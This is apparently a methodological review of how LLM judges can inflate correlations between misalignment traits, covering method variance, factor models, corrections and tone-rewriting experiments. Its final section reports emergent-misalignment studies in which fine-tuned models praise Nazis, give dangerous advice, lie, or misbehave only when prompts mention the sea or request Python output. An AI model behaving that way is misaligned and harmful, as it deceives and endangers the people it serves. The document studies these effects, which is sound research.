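Closely related traits can also correlate weakly across informants when the trait share is low. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, a tutorial on such designs, notes that studies have often found surprisingly low agreement between methods. So we need to compare the correlation between different traits across informants with the informants' agreement on a single trait. If their scores for the same trait correlate at 0.15, a correlation of 0.10 between different traits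 isn't small.

The wording of the questions matters as well as who answers them. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* compared two questionnaires for the same five traits, one phrased in terms of competence and one not. The first component explained 45% of the variance in the competence version and 37% in the other. If all pairs of traits were equally correlated, those correlations would be about 0.31 and 0.21. Rubrics for judges could have a similar effect, for example if each describes good behaviour as what a competent assistant would do. Using two judges with the same rubrics would not reveal this effect.

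Research on mental illness gives more support to a general factor. Symptoms of different disorders tend to occur together, and some psychologists attribute this to a general factor of psychopathology. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* cites the manual of a widely used child behaviour checklist, where total problem scores from children, parents and teachers correlate at 0.54 on average, with a range of 0.21 to 0.80 depending on who is compared. If each total reflected only that rater's bias, these correlations should be near zero. But parents may discuss a child and form the same opinion, which would raise the correlation even if the opinion were wrong. Similar training could have the same effect on language model judges, even though they don't confer.

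### Human raters and self-report as other methods

Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared three methods of scoring ordinary traits, rather than misalignment, in 25 models. Each model answered a questionnaire about its own behaviour and responded five times to each of 20 open-ended prompts. The three judges described earlier rated all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how closely the methods agree on each trait across the models.

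| Trait | Humans and judges | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Human and judge ratings agree moderately on most traits, while self-reports mostly correlate weakly with both. Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings, but 25 models are too few to rule out a true correlation of zero. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user, giving structured answers and showing enthusiasm, which are much of what makes a chatbot seem like a good assistant. Models that described themselves as responsive got high ratings from the judges but not especially high ones from people. One explanation is that language models share a learned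 idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which influences both their self-descriptions and their judgements.

Contreras tested this idea with an inequality. Suppose the three methods have only responsiveness in common, and that self-report, the judges and the humans correlate with it at *a*, *b* and *c*, none of them negative. Self-report and the judges then correlate at *ab*, the humans and the judges at *bc*, and self-report and the humans at *ac*. The product of the first two correlations, *ab*²*c*, can't exceed *ac*, because *b*² can't exceed 1. So if a single common factor explains all three correlations, the one between self-report and the humans must be at least as large as the product of the other two.

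That product is about 0.32, and the observed correlation is only 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't easily explain the violation, because it would shrink both sides of the inequality in the same proportion. But with 25 models, all three correlations are uncertain. The observed value is 0.14 below the bound, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 below to 0.07 above, so a single common factor remains possible.

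If the estimates stayed the same, the interval would just exclude zero with about 60 models, and a new study would need about 120 to have an 80% chance of detecting the violation. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), but this was one of five traits and the test did not correct for multiple comparisons. An earlier version of the analysis rejected the single factor. Contreras then found that it had not reverse-scored some questionnaire items, and the corrected result was weaker.

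Even a much larger study could miss shared reactions with this test. Suppose each method correlates with the true trait at 0.7, so that every pair of methods correlates at 0.49. If self-report and the judges also share a bias that adds 0.20, their correlation rises to 0.69. The lower bound on the correlation between self-report and the humans is then 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.34. The actual correlation of 0.49 is well above that, so the test misses the bias. Finding no violation is therefore very weak evidence that the methods share nothing, although a violation is evidence that they do share something.

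The study also contains some evidence against a strong bias that only language models share. On individual responses, the judges agreed with one another at 0.83 for guardedness and 0.32 for deference. The average human rating agreed with the average judge at only 0.60 and 0.14, but the human ratings had low reliability. Correcting for this raises the figures to about 0.91 and 0.31, so people seem to have agreed with the judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. The comparison is rough because people rated responses chosen to cover a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise the correlation. People and judges may also share some reactions to tone.

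Human ratings could be a practical second method if researchers collected enough of them. The median model in this study had 37 ratings, which gave its responsiveness score a reliability of 0.47. Reaching 0.80 would take about 170 ratings per model, if further ratings were of similar quality. At the study's rate of $2.50 for a session with six usable ratings, paying raters for all 25 models would cost about $1,800. Long misalignment tests would cost more because they take longer to read.

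Each person also rated all five traits after reading a response, which makes a halo effect more likely. Asking each person about only one trait would reduce it. Contreras released the ratings, so other researchers could calculate correlations such as the one between the judges' guardedness scores and the human boldness scores. These correlations would show how much of the correlation between ordinary traits disappears when people replace one of the judges.

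### A trait-by-method study of simulated personas

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied Campbell and Fiske's tests to language models playing the part of particular people. The subjects here are the personas, not the models. One set consisted of 75 fictional characters and public figures, and two others each had 100 personas based on anonymous users' conversations with chatbots. The researchers measured six personality traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination, in three ways:

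- a questionnaire in which the persona rates itself;
- 30 situations with a fixed set of possible actions, each of which already has a score;
- 18 open-ended questions, with a language model judge scoring the answers.

Only the open-ended questions involve a judge. The study repeated the measurements with four models playing the personas and several ways of describing each persona.

For the characters and public figures, scores for the same trait from different methods had an average correlation of 0.73. This correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of tests. It was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68% of tests, compared with 75% and 63% for the two sets of anonymous users.

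The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination's correlations across methods exceeded the same-method correlations only 18% of the time. That low rate may partly reflect a real overlap between creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, another of the six traits, because both belong to the broader trait of openness.

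Zhang and colleagues argue that a response style that moved all six traits together would not separate the traits in this way. That is true if the scores measure only the style. But if the model plays some personas more favourably than others in the questionnaire, the situations and the open-ended answers alike, the overlap between methods is close to 1, and the traits can pass all three tests while showing a spurious general factor. The researchers say their tests can't rule out a bias from using the same model throughout.

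The only outside source for comparison was an online community's votes on the personalities of the characters and public figures. Self-reports correlated with these votes at 0.62, choices in situations at 0.57 and open-ended answers at 0.52. Self-reports correlated more strongly with the other two methods, at 0.80 and 0.71. The extra agreement may come from the shared model, but the votes are also noisy and cover only the five broad traits, which would lower their correlations.

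When two other language models rescored the open-ended answers, the overall correlations changed by an average of only 0.019. This could mean that all three judges were accurate or that they shared the same errors. The situations with fixed scores are a more informative comparison because their scores don't depend on how a judge reacts to the persona's writing.

### Separating quality from shared reactions

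In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to estimate what several judges share besides the quality they are supposed to measure. Their method treats each judge's score as depending on the true quality of an answer and on one or more confounders, which are other features, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. The method does not require known correct scores.

One version converts the correlations among the judges into direct links, meaning the relationship between two judges that remains when all the other judges' scores are held constant. It then splits these links into a small number of connections between particular judges and a few broad patterns that affect many judges, and treats the strongest broad pattern as quality. Another version looks for three groups of judges whose scores are unrelated once quality and the confounder are known, and uses the joint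 pattern across the three groups to separate quality from the confounder.

The researchers tested the method on 12 human-labeled datasets, with 11 to 20 fairly small language models as judges. The method had the lowest error on all six datasets with graded scores, with a mean improvement of 17% over averaging the judges' scores. On the six with categories or preferences, one of its two versions was the most accurate on five. In a dataset of peer reviews, one estimated confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which is some evidence that the method detects surface features that a judge might react to.

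Using the method to test for a general factor of misalignment would be harder. If most judges react more strongly to hostility than to deception, hostility will be the strongest shared pattern in their deception scores, and the method would label it as quality. Zhao and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the right pattern. This would help only if the human raters reacted less to hostility than the judges did.

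The version based on broad patterns also assumes that quality and the confounders affect the judges in orthogonal patterns. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying them judge by judge and adding up the products gives zero. The assumption fails if every judge raises the deception score both when a model deceives and when it sounds hostile, because all the products are then positive. Small departures do little harm, and the researchers have an adjustment for larger ones, which improved the results in simulations where the patterns overlapped. But if all the judges weigh deception and hostility in the same proportion, the two merge into one pattern that no adjustment can separate, so the method works best when judges differ in what they react to.

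### Confirmatory models and their demands

Averaging the three groups of correlations treats all traits and judges alike. A confirmatory factor model gives each trait and each method its own unobserved factor and estimates each score's shares of variance separately. The linear model that Oberski and colleagues start from assumes that the method factors are unrelated to one another and to the traits, which means ψ = 0 in the notation used here.

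This assumption is convenient because it keeps the number of unknowns from exceeding the number of correlations. Three traits and two judges give six scores, and so 15 correlations. There are also 15 unknowns: six trait shares, six method shares and three true correlations between traits. Estimating the judge overlap as well would add a sixteenth, and the model would no longer have a unique solution.

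With more traits there are enough correlations to estimate the overlap. Ten traits and two judges give 190 correlations for 86 unknowns. But if the shares are equal across traits, ψ can't be determined however many traits there are, as the equations for equal shares showed. The information needed to estimate it comes entirely from differences between traits. For example, if both judges react strongly to tone when scoring manipulation and barely react to it when scoring file deletion, the overlap should raise the cross-judge correlations much more for manipulation than for file deletion. When the shares are similar across traits, the correlations contain little of this information and the estimates become unstable.

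Psychologists have estimated this overlap between human informants. *Mental health among children and adolescents* fitted such a model to a questionnaire on five traits, completed by 1,284 Chilean adolescents and their parents. The method factors for the two informants correlated at 0.38. Even this moderate overlap, entered as ψ in the worked example, would give an inferred φ of 0.50 when the true value is 0.40.

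The share of variance due to method also varied widely in that study. It was 1% for adolescents' reports of helpful behaviour and 41% for their reports of emotional symptoms. *Construct-related validity of the strengths and difficulties questionnaires*, which used children, parents and teachers as informants, found more method than trait variance in six of nine ratings, including all those by parents.

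A single method factor for each judge may be too simple. *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students' Inclusion* compared teachers' ratings of 329 students with the students' own ratings on three aspects of inclusion at school. Teachers who overestimated a student on one aspect tended to do so on the others, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.70. But a model with a single method factor fitted significantly worse than one with a separate factor for each aspect. A judge might similarly have a broad reaction to a subject model's manner and further reactions that depend on the rubric. Modeling both would add unknowns to estimate.

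These models often fail. In the study of competence-related phrasing, the researchers tried two confirmatory models with a general factor for each questionnaire. Both gave impossible estimates of the relationships between the factors, implying a negative variance for some combination of them. This probably happened because the two general factors were almost identical and the models couldn't separate them. Two judges whose reactions overlap strongly could cause the same failure. A researcher who then fixes the overlap at zero to get a solution assumes that the main source of error doesn't exist.

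The number of subject models is an even more basic limit, because standard estimation needs more subjects than scores per subject. If two judges scored Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours, each subject model would have 74 scores, so the study would need at least 75 models instead of 24 for the calculation to run, and far more for precise estimates. A common rule of thumb is five subjects per unknown parameter, or about 430 subject models for ten traits and two judges.

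With a few dozen subject models, it is safer to use the three averages and calculate φ for a range of possible overlaps. The averages are uncertain too. If 20 trait scores correlate at about 0.4 on average, the margin of error is roughly ±0.15 with 24 independent subject models and ±0.07 with 100. Models from the same developer aren't fully independent, so the real margins would be wider.

Researchers could cheaply obtain more subjects by training or prompting many versions of one model, as some of the studies described earlier did. More subjects would make estimates of the method share and the inferred correlations more precise. But the versions may differ in tone much more or much less than models from different developers, and the method share depends on those differences. Researchers would therefore need to check these estimates against a smaller set of models from different developers.

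## Correcting the scores when there is only one judge

Many studies have only one judge's scores, and rescoring every answer with a second judge or with people can be expensive. Psychologists have developed several corrections for this situation, which we can compare on the earlier example. In that example, the trait share is 0.60, the method share is 0.30, random error is 0.10 and the true trait correlation is 0.40, so two traits appear to correlate at 0.54.

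*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives a general reason to expect little from corrections that use only the scores. Researchers can't estimate how much variance a source contributes unless they vary it. With only one judge and one prompt, they can't separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers. Zhu built 210 short science answers with known correct verdicts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 with usable output, the judge got 4.7% of verdicts wrong. Yet a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered alpha to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it back. A judge's reaction to a model's usual tone is also a repeated error, so it can make scores look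 more consistent in the same way.

Zhu recommends using known correct scores or several wordings of the judge's prompt. Different wordings show how much the scores depend on the instructions, but if tone affects the judge's scores under every wording, that effect would still look like part of the trait.

Having known scores to calibrate a judge against doesn't automatically help either. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, subtracting each judge's average deviation from human scores on 100 essays reduced its typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points out of 1000. Rescaling the scores as well reduced it to 154. But shifting or rescaling all of a judge's scores doesn't affect the correlations between them, so this kind of calibration would leave the general factor unchanged.

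### Harman's single-factor test

Harman's test is a popular check for common method variance. Researchers run a factor analysis on all their measures, and if the first factor explains less than half the variance, they conclude that method variance isn't a problem.

When ten unrelated traits have a method share of 0.30, the judge causes every correlation in the table. The traits still pass this test because the first component explains only 37% of the variance. They would fail only if the method share exceeded 0.44.

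A general factor can fail the test even when it is real. Suppose the judge has no shared reaction, the trait share is 0.90, and the true correlation is 0.60. Ten traits then correlate at 0.54, and the first component explains 59% of the variance. The general alignment factor that Petrova and Burden reported, at 60.2%, would also fail, but we can't tell from this whether it came from the judge.

The result also depends on the study's design. Three unrelated traits with a method share of 0.30 fail at 53%, while ten pass. In the earlier example of averaging, ten unrelated traits with the same judge pass at 49% with 25 answers per trait and fail at 53% with 100. Huynh and Chin (2026), in *Zombie Diagnostic Tests that Refuse to Die*, similarly found in simulations that the test's results varied with the reliability of the measures, the strength of the correlations and the number of constructs.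 They also reviewed the test's use in information systems research and found no study in which it had detected method variance.

A newer version of the test compares a one-factor model with a model that has a separate factor for each trait. Researchers dismiss method variance if the one-factor model fits worse, but it will fit worse even when a judge has added 0.30 to every correlation, if the traits are still clearly distinct. Podsakoff and colleagues recommend against both versions. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2021), in *The biasing effect of common method variance*, reach the same conclusion about the test by algebra instead of simulation.

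A simulation in *Common methods variance detection in business research* (Fuller et al., 2016) suggests that small effects do no harm, in which case a test that detects only large ones might be good enough. But that result depends on random error, most of which disappears when researchers average over many answers.

### Adding a method factor to the model

Researchers can also keep a factor for each trait and add a method factor that affects every score. This requires several scores per trait, for example from separate sets of prompts. Researchers don't have to measure tone or say what the method factor represents.

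If each set of prompts gives a score with the shares in the main example, two scores for the same trait correlate at 0.90, and two scores for different traits correlate at 0.54. All of these solutions reproduce both correlations exactly.

| Variance assigned to the method factor | Variance assigned to the trait factor | Correlation between trait factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
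| 0.54 | 0.36 | 0 |

The second row is the true one, but nothing in the data favours it. If the judge reacts more strongly on some rubrics than on others, there may be a single best solution, but Podsakoff and colleagues warn that its method factor can still contain real relationships between the traits.

The technique has done badly in simulations. Podsakoff and colleagues cite one by Richardson and colleagues (2009), in which the technique correctly identified the presence or absence of method variance only about 41% of the time. *Assessing Common Method Bias* tested a variant that 76 studies had used since 2007. The variant's estimates of method variance were negligible whether the simulated data contained a lot of bias, some or none. In a third simulation, by Spector and colleagues (2019), fitting one method factor when there were actually several sometimes gave larger errors than fitting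 none. The same problem could easily arise with a language model judge whose scores are affected by warmth on some rubrics and by length on others.

The last row of the table is a bifactor model. It has one general factor that affects every score and a narrower factor for each trait, and it assumes that these factors are uncorrelated. Researchers often use bifactor models to argue for a general factor because they separate what all the scores share from what is specific to each trait. In the example, the general factor accounts for 0.54 of the variance in each score. The model can't separate the 0.24 that comes from the real relationship between the traits from the 0.30 that comes from the judge.

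Omega hierarchical, a common summary of a bifactor model, is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. With ten traits and three sets of prompts for each, it would be 0.93 here, with about 0.41 coming from the subject models and 0.52 from the judge.

### Subtracting each model's average

A judge's negative reaction to a model's manner lowers all of that model's scores. One remedy is to subtract the model's average across the traits from each of its trait scores, which psychologists call centring. Centring removes a reaction that affects every trait equally, but it also removes any real general tendency and forces the remaining correlations to be negative on average.

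After centring, each model's *k* scores sum to zero, so the variance of their sum is also zero. If every trait has variance *v* and every pair has covariance *c*, the variance of the sum is *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*. Setting this to zero gives

*c* / *v* = −1 / (*k* − 1)

Ten traits will therefore correlate at −0.11 on average, regardless of how strongly they correlated before or why, so a researcher who sees the average fall from 0.54 to −0.11 learns nothing about the judge from the drop.

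In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether each transcript of a conversation about depression contained enough evidence to assess each of nine symptoms, using five judging protocols. Judgements of different symptoms under the same protocol correlated at 0.309 on average. After the researchers subtracted each participant's mean, the correlation fell to −0.069.

With nine symptoms, the formula gives −0.125. The actual figure was probably closer to zero because each participant's mean covered all five protocols, so the deviations within one protocol didn't have to sum to zero. Xu and colleagues warn that centring changes the structure of the correlations.

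Centring probably removed some real variation. In the study's main data, 74.1% of judgements on interviews from a Chinese hospital found sufficient evidence, compared with 1.9% in a collection of English interviews. A thorough clinical interview covers many symptoms, so evidence about one tends to come with evidence about others. Centring would likewise remove a real difference between models that generally behave well and models that generally behave badly.

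The same arithmetic may explain why human raters in *LLM Judges as Raters* showed much less halo when the statistical model covered only people. The audit subtracted predicted scores, which depend on each essay's estimated quality. With only two raters, each one's overall impression of an essay strongly affects that estimate, so the subtraction also removes much of the halo. Adding 11 language model judges makes the estimate depend less on either person. With only one judge, this method would remove nearly all of the judge's halo and could wrongly suggest that there was none.

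### Partialling out a measured tone score

A more targeted correction measures tone directly. Researchers score the hostility of each subject model's answers, average those scores, and remove from each trait score the part that this average predicts. The correlation between what remains of two trait scores is their partial correlation.

How well this works depends on the reliability *q* of the tone score, which here means its squared correlation with the judge's actual reaction. When the two traits have the same method share,

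partial correlation = (*r* − *q*μ) / (1 − *q*μ)

| Reliability of tone score | Partial correlation, true correlation 0.40 | Partial correlation, unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0 (no correction) | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Even with a perfect measure of tone, the corrected correlation is 0.34 instead of the true 0.40, because the scores still contain noise. Removing the judge's reaction leaves a variance of 0.70, of which 0.60 is trait and 0.10 is noise. The trait therefore makes up 86% of the remaining variance, and 0.86 × 0.40 = 0.34. Researchers can estimate the noise by comparing scores from two halves of the prompts, then divide 0.34 by 0.86 to recover 0.40. When the tone measure has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation is 0.39, which is close to the true value only because the leftover judge reaction happens to offset the noise.

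If the tone score has a reliability of 0.5, ten unrelated traits still correlate at 0.18 after the correction, and their first component explains 26% of the variance. A perfectly repeatable tone score can still have low reliability in this sense if it measures the wrong aspect of tone, as when a classifier measures hostility but the judge reacts to condescension.

Podsakoff and colleagues think it is valuable to measure a suspected source of bias directly when researchers can identify it and measure it well. But the correction covers only that source, and they doubt it can usually remove the effects of implicit theories. If a judge assumes that deceptive models also seek power, controlling for tone won't remove that assumption's effect on the scores.

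The correction can also remove too much. Suppose the judge ignores tone, and real malice causes the correlations between traits. The trait share is 0.90 and the true correlation is 0.60, so the observed correlation is again 0.54. Malicious models also sound hostile, and hostility correlates with malice at 0.75. Each trait score then correlates with tone at 0.55, as in the main example, where the judge's reaction is the cause. Partialling out tone again lowers the correlation between traits to 0.34, but here the correction removes correlation that malice caused.

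The two cases produce the same correlations, so no analysis of those correlations can tell them apart. Using the same judge to score tone adds another risk of over-correction. If the judge rates deceptive answers as more hostile than they sound, its tone scores will partly reflect deception, and correcting for tone will remove some of the differences in deception that researchers want to keep.

### Marker variables

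A marker variable is an extra measure that should be unrelated to the traits but vulnerable to the same bias. Here it would be a harmless quality of the subject models' answers, scored by the same judge. If the marker is unrelated to the traits, any correlation between its scores and the trait scores must come from the judge.

In a well-known version of the correction, researchers subtract the marker's correlation with the traits from the observed correlation and divide the result by one minus the marker's correlation. A marker with a method share of 0.30 correlates with the traits at 0.30, so the corrected correlation is (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.34, the same as with a perfect tone score. Another version adds the marker to a regression as a control variable. This removes much less, leaving a partial correlation of 0.49, because only 30% of the marker's variance is the judge's reaction.

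Podsakoff and colleagues cite three criteria for a good marker: it should be chosen in advance, unrelated to the traits in theory, and similar to them in content and format. Such a marker is hard to find for misalignment. A model's use of British spelling, for example, is unrelated to deception, but the judge can check it without forming an impression. If the method share for spelling is 0.04, the marker correlates with the traits at only 0.11, and the correction leaves a correlation of 0.48.

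A marker based on how thoughtful an answer seems would be more open to the judge's impressions. But more capable models probably give more thoughtful answers, and capability may also improve their behaviour. If that real relationship raises the marker's correlation with the traits by 0.15, to 0.45, the corrected correlation falls to 0.16, well below the true value.

Researchers could use several markers and report the range of results. Markers still can't detect a judge's assumptions about which bad behaviours go together, because a marker is by design not one of those behaviours.

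### Rewriting the answers in another tone

A rewriting experiment could separate malice from the judge's reaction. If the conduct is the same in both versions of an answer, any consistent difference between their scores comes from the judge. Nobody appears to have done this experiment for misalignment traits.

For each trait, researchers would take a few hundred answers from many subject models and have a language model rewrite each one twice, once in a neutral tone and once in a hostile tone. Comparing the two rewrites with each other is better than comparing them with the original, because both rewrites will contain any changes that rewriting itself makes, such as smoother grammar. The judge would score every version in a separate call with the usual rubric. Other raters would score the tone of the rewrites and of the subject models' original answers on the same scale.

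The tone sensitivity of a trait is the average difference in its score divided by the average difference in tone. If the hostile versions are two points more hostile and get deception scores one point higher, the sensitivity is 0.5.

If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sensitivities of two traits, *d* is the standard deviation of tone across the subject models, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the standard deviations of the two trait scores, the reaction to tone should produce a correlation of

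*s*₁*s*₂*d*² / (*D*₁*D*₂)

Doing this for every pair of traits gives a predicted spurious correlation matrix. In the next table, the sensitivities are 0.5 for deception, 0.4 for power-seeking and −0.3 for flattery. The flattery value is negative because hostile answers seem less flattering. As in the earlier example of a judge that reacts to hostility, the subject models' tone has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and each trait score has a variance of 0.30. The observed correlations are invented.

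| Pair of traits | Observed | Predicted from tone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and power-seeking | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Deception and flattery | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.48 |
| Power-seeking and flattery | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0.41 |

To get the last column, we subtract the predicted correlation and then allow for the variance that tone added to each score. The correction lowers the first correlation and raises the other two. Flattery looks largely separate from the other two traits before the correction, but afterwards all three are about equally related.

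This calculation assumes that tone is unrelated to the traits. If malicious models sound hostile, researchers should instead correct each model's trait scores by subtracting the tone sensitivity times the model's deviation from the average tone. In the case where malice causes the tone but tone does not affect the judge's scores, the sensitivity is zero, so the correlation stays at 0.54. In the main example, the same procedure gives 0.34, or 0.40 after allowing for noise. The tone scores must be precise, because any error in a model's tone score enters all its corrected trait scores and creates a new shared error. Averaging tone over hundreds of answers would make random error small.

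Alternatively, researchers could rewrite every answer in a neutral tone and compute the correlations from the scores of the rewrites. They wouldn't need to measure tone, but a study the size of Petrova and Burden's would require almost 22,000 rewrites and as many new scores.

The sensitivities need to be estimated fairly precisely too. If the difference between two versions' scores has a standard deviation of one point, a sensitivity of 0.5 estimated from 100 pairs would have a margin of error of about 0.1. Because the method share depends on the square of the sensitivity, it could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.43. With 400 pairs, the range narrows to between 0.24 and 0.36.

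The judge's reaction to very hostile rewrites may also be a poor guide to its reaction to ordinary differences in tone between chatbots, which probably range from warm to curt. Adding a warm and a curt version would show whether the reaction is proportional across that range. A small effect of tone wouldn't rule out reactions to other features, such as length, formatting and polish, which would need their own rewrites.

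### Checking that the conduct stayed the same

A language model asked to make an answer hostile might add a threat, and one asked to make it neutral might drop a lie. Either change would justify a different score. Before the rewrite, researchers should therefore list what the subject model did in each answer, including any false claims, refusals, disclosures and recommendations. People who don't know which model wrote the answer can check whether each item appears in both versions. If the subject model also took actions, such as deleting files, researchers should keep the record of those actions unchanged and have only the surrounding prose rewritten.

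Xu and colleagues set a useful precedent by editing the depression transcripts in controlled ways, for example by adding a denial of a symptom or having the speaker retract an earlier statement. They made the edits with a model from a different family than the judges. In a blinded check, people identified the intended result of the edits 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the type of edit, while individual language model judges did so 4% to 28% of the time. Those judgements were harder than comparing two versions of an answer, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on another language model for this check.

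Two controls would also help. The first is a rewrite that changes the wording but not the tone, which shows how much scores move because of rewriting alone. The second changes the conduct but keeps the tone, for example by replacing a lie with the truth, and shows whether scores respond to the behaviour they are supposed to measure. This would identify a judge that is useless because its scores respond to neither tone nor conduct, even though its tone sensitivity is zero.

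For some traits, tone is part of the conduct. A hostile version of a flattering answer may no longer be flattering, and a threat may be manipulative because of how it sounds. Researchers can leave out answers that fail the human check, but the remaining answers may not be typical. For these traits, it may not be possible to clearly separate the judge's bias from a correct reading of the rubric.

### Regression models of judge bias

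*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a suitable way to analyse such an experiment. It uses regression to estimate how scores depend on the subject model, the judge, the question and features of the answer. The regression is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. For scores on a scale such as 1 to 10, the regression assumes a continuous underlying score and estimates the cut-off points that divide it into categories, so one step on the scale can represent a larger difference than another.

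In one of their examples, judges choose between pairs of answers, and the regression estimates how strongly each judge prefers the longer one. A version for tone could use

underlying score = level of the original answer + slope for the trait × tone

Because each original answer has its own level, the slope depends only on differences between that answer's rewrites. Without the rewrites, a regression would have the same problem as partial correlation, because the slope would combine the judge's reaction to hostility with any real tendency for hostile answers to be worse. With only one judge, it would also be impossible to separate the judge's general preference for a particular subject model from that model's quality. Dubois and colleagues use simulated data throughout, so their examples show how the method works but not how biased real judges are.

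Their regression for length treats the judges' slopes as draws from a common distribution, which makes the estimates more stable when some judges have little data. Treating the traits' slopes the same way would help when some traits have few rewrites, but it would also pull the slopes towards each other. If hostility raises most scores but lowers the flattery score, the estimated slope for flattery could be too close to zero.

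Dubois and colleagues also remove the estimated differences between judges from the regression, generate new scores and see how much more the judges would agree. Researchers could similarly set every subject model's tone to the same value, generate new trait scores and recompute the correlations. The estimate of the general factor would then reflect the uncertainty in the slopes.

They also suggest defining a range of effects too small to matter, and mention 0.1 standard deviations as a common limit. That limit may be too generous for a general factor. Suppose a typical difference in tone between models moves single-answer scores by 0.1 standard deviations, which adds a variance of 0.01. If real differences between models have a variance of 0.02, and averaging 100 answers reduces the noise to 0.01, the method share is 0.25. Setting the limit on the predicted method share would be safer.

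If the judge's sensitivity to tone is high, researchers can change the rubric and repeat the experiment. Podsakoff and colleagues recommend wording questionnaire items neutrally where possible, because people tend to endorse items that sound socially desirable. For a judge, this could mean replacing a word such as "evil" with a description of specific acts, or dropping the requirement to be respectful from a rubric on deception. The change has worked if the judge becomes less sensitive to tone and still detects the lies.

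## Whether traits still go together when the judge is removed

To remove the judge, researchers have to score some traits another way, such as with an answer key, a program that checks what a model did, or measurements of activity inside the model. Most studies that do this change one model's training and then measure several of its behaviours, rather than comparing many released models.

### Emergent misalignment with and without a judge

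Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The best-known result, the misalignment rate on the usual eight questions, depends on a judge.

Another of their results comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs. Its multiple-choice version has fixed correct answers, so scoring it doesn't require a judge. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the misaligned models got 47.4% of these questions right, fewer than the original model. This suggests that truthfulness got worse along with the judged answers. But a wrong choice doesn't show whether a model is lying or has lost knowledge in training.

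In a newer experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. On the usual questions, the judge found no misaligned answers, and accuracy on TruthfulQA matched the original model's. When the questions mentioned the sea, some answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry" and 8.7% for one about being bored on a fishing trip.

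The same model wrote both sets of answers, so neither its usual manner nor a general loss of knowledge can explain the difference. The TruthfulQA questions didn't mention the sea, so this experiment can't show whether truthfulness also falls when a question mentions the sea. Adding sea-related wording to those questions would test this without a judge.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions at most 0.4% of the time. When asked to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. A judge might rate answers as misaligned because they are formatted as code, but the format was the same for every mixture, so this can't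 explain why the rate rose with the share of insecure code.

Such a model would get good trait scores in a study that used only ordinary prompts. A common cause of many bad behaviours could therefore exist inside a model without contributing to a general factor.

### Harmless training data and longer answers

Critics of emergent misalignment doubt both the measurements and the explanation. In the experiments on aesthetic and scatological preferences described earlier, which used the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, a judge marked 5.88% and 4.52% of answers as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline that harmless training can produce. In *Position*, they also scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. An effect of about 5% could therefore be due to the choice of judge, the strangeness of the training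 data, or both.

The baseline is a serious problem for experiments that report small effects and have no control. It is less of a problem for the fish experiment, where the rates were similarly small but the ordinary versions of the questions gave 0%. The rates of 25% and 43% with the Python prompt are well above the baseline.

If the harmless training really did make Llama behave badly, that could still be evidence that bad behaviours go together. Gupta and colleagues point out that further training can erode a model's earlier safety training. Deception, dangerous advice and discrimination might then all increase because that safety training had been suppressing all three. The behaviours would then have a real common cause, even if the model hadn't adopted a villainous persona.

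In their critique, Rao and colleagues alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky and safe financial advice, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first about 40 safe examples removed most of it. A second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the second round did make the model misaligned again. They conclude that both misalignment and realignment depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

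Training on long answers may have affected this result by changing how the model behaved, or only by making its answers longer, since judges sometimes score longer answers higher. Scoring shortened versions of the same answers would help separate these effects.

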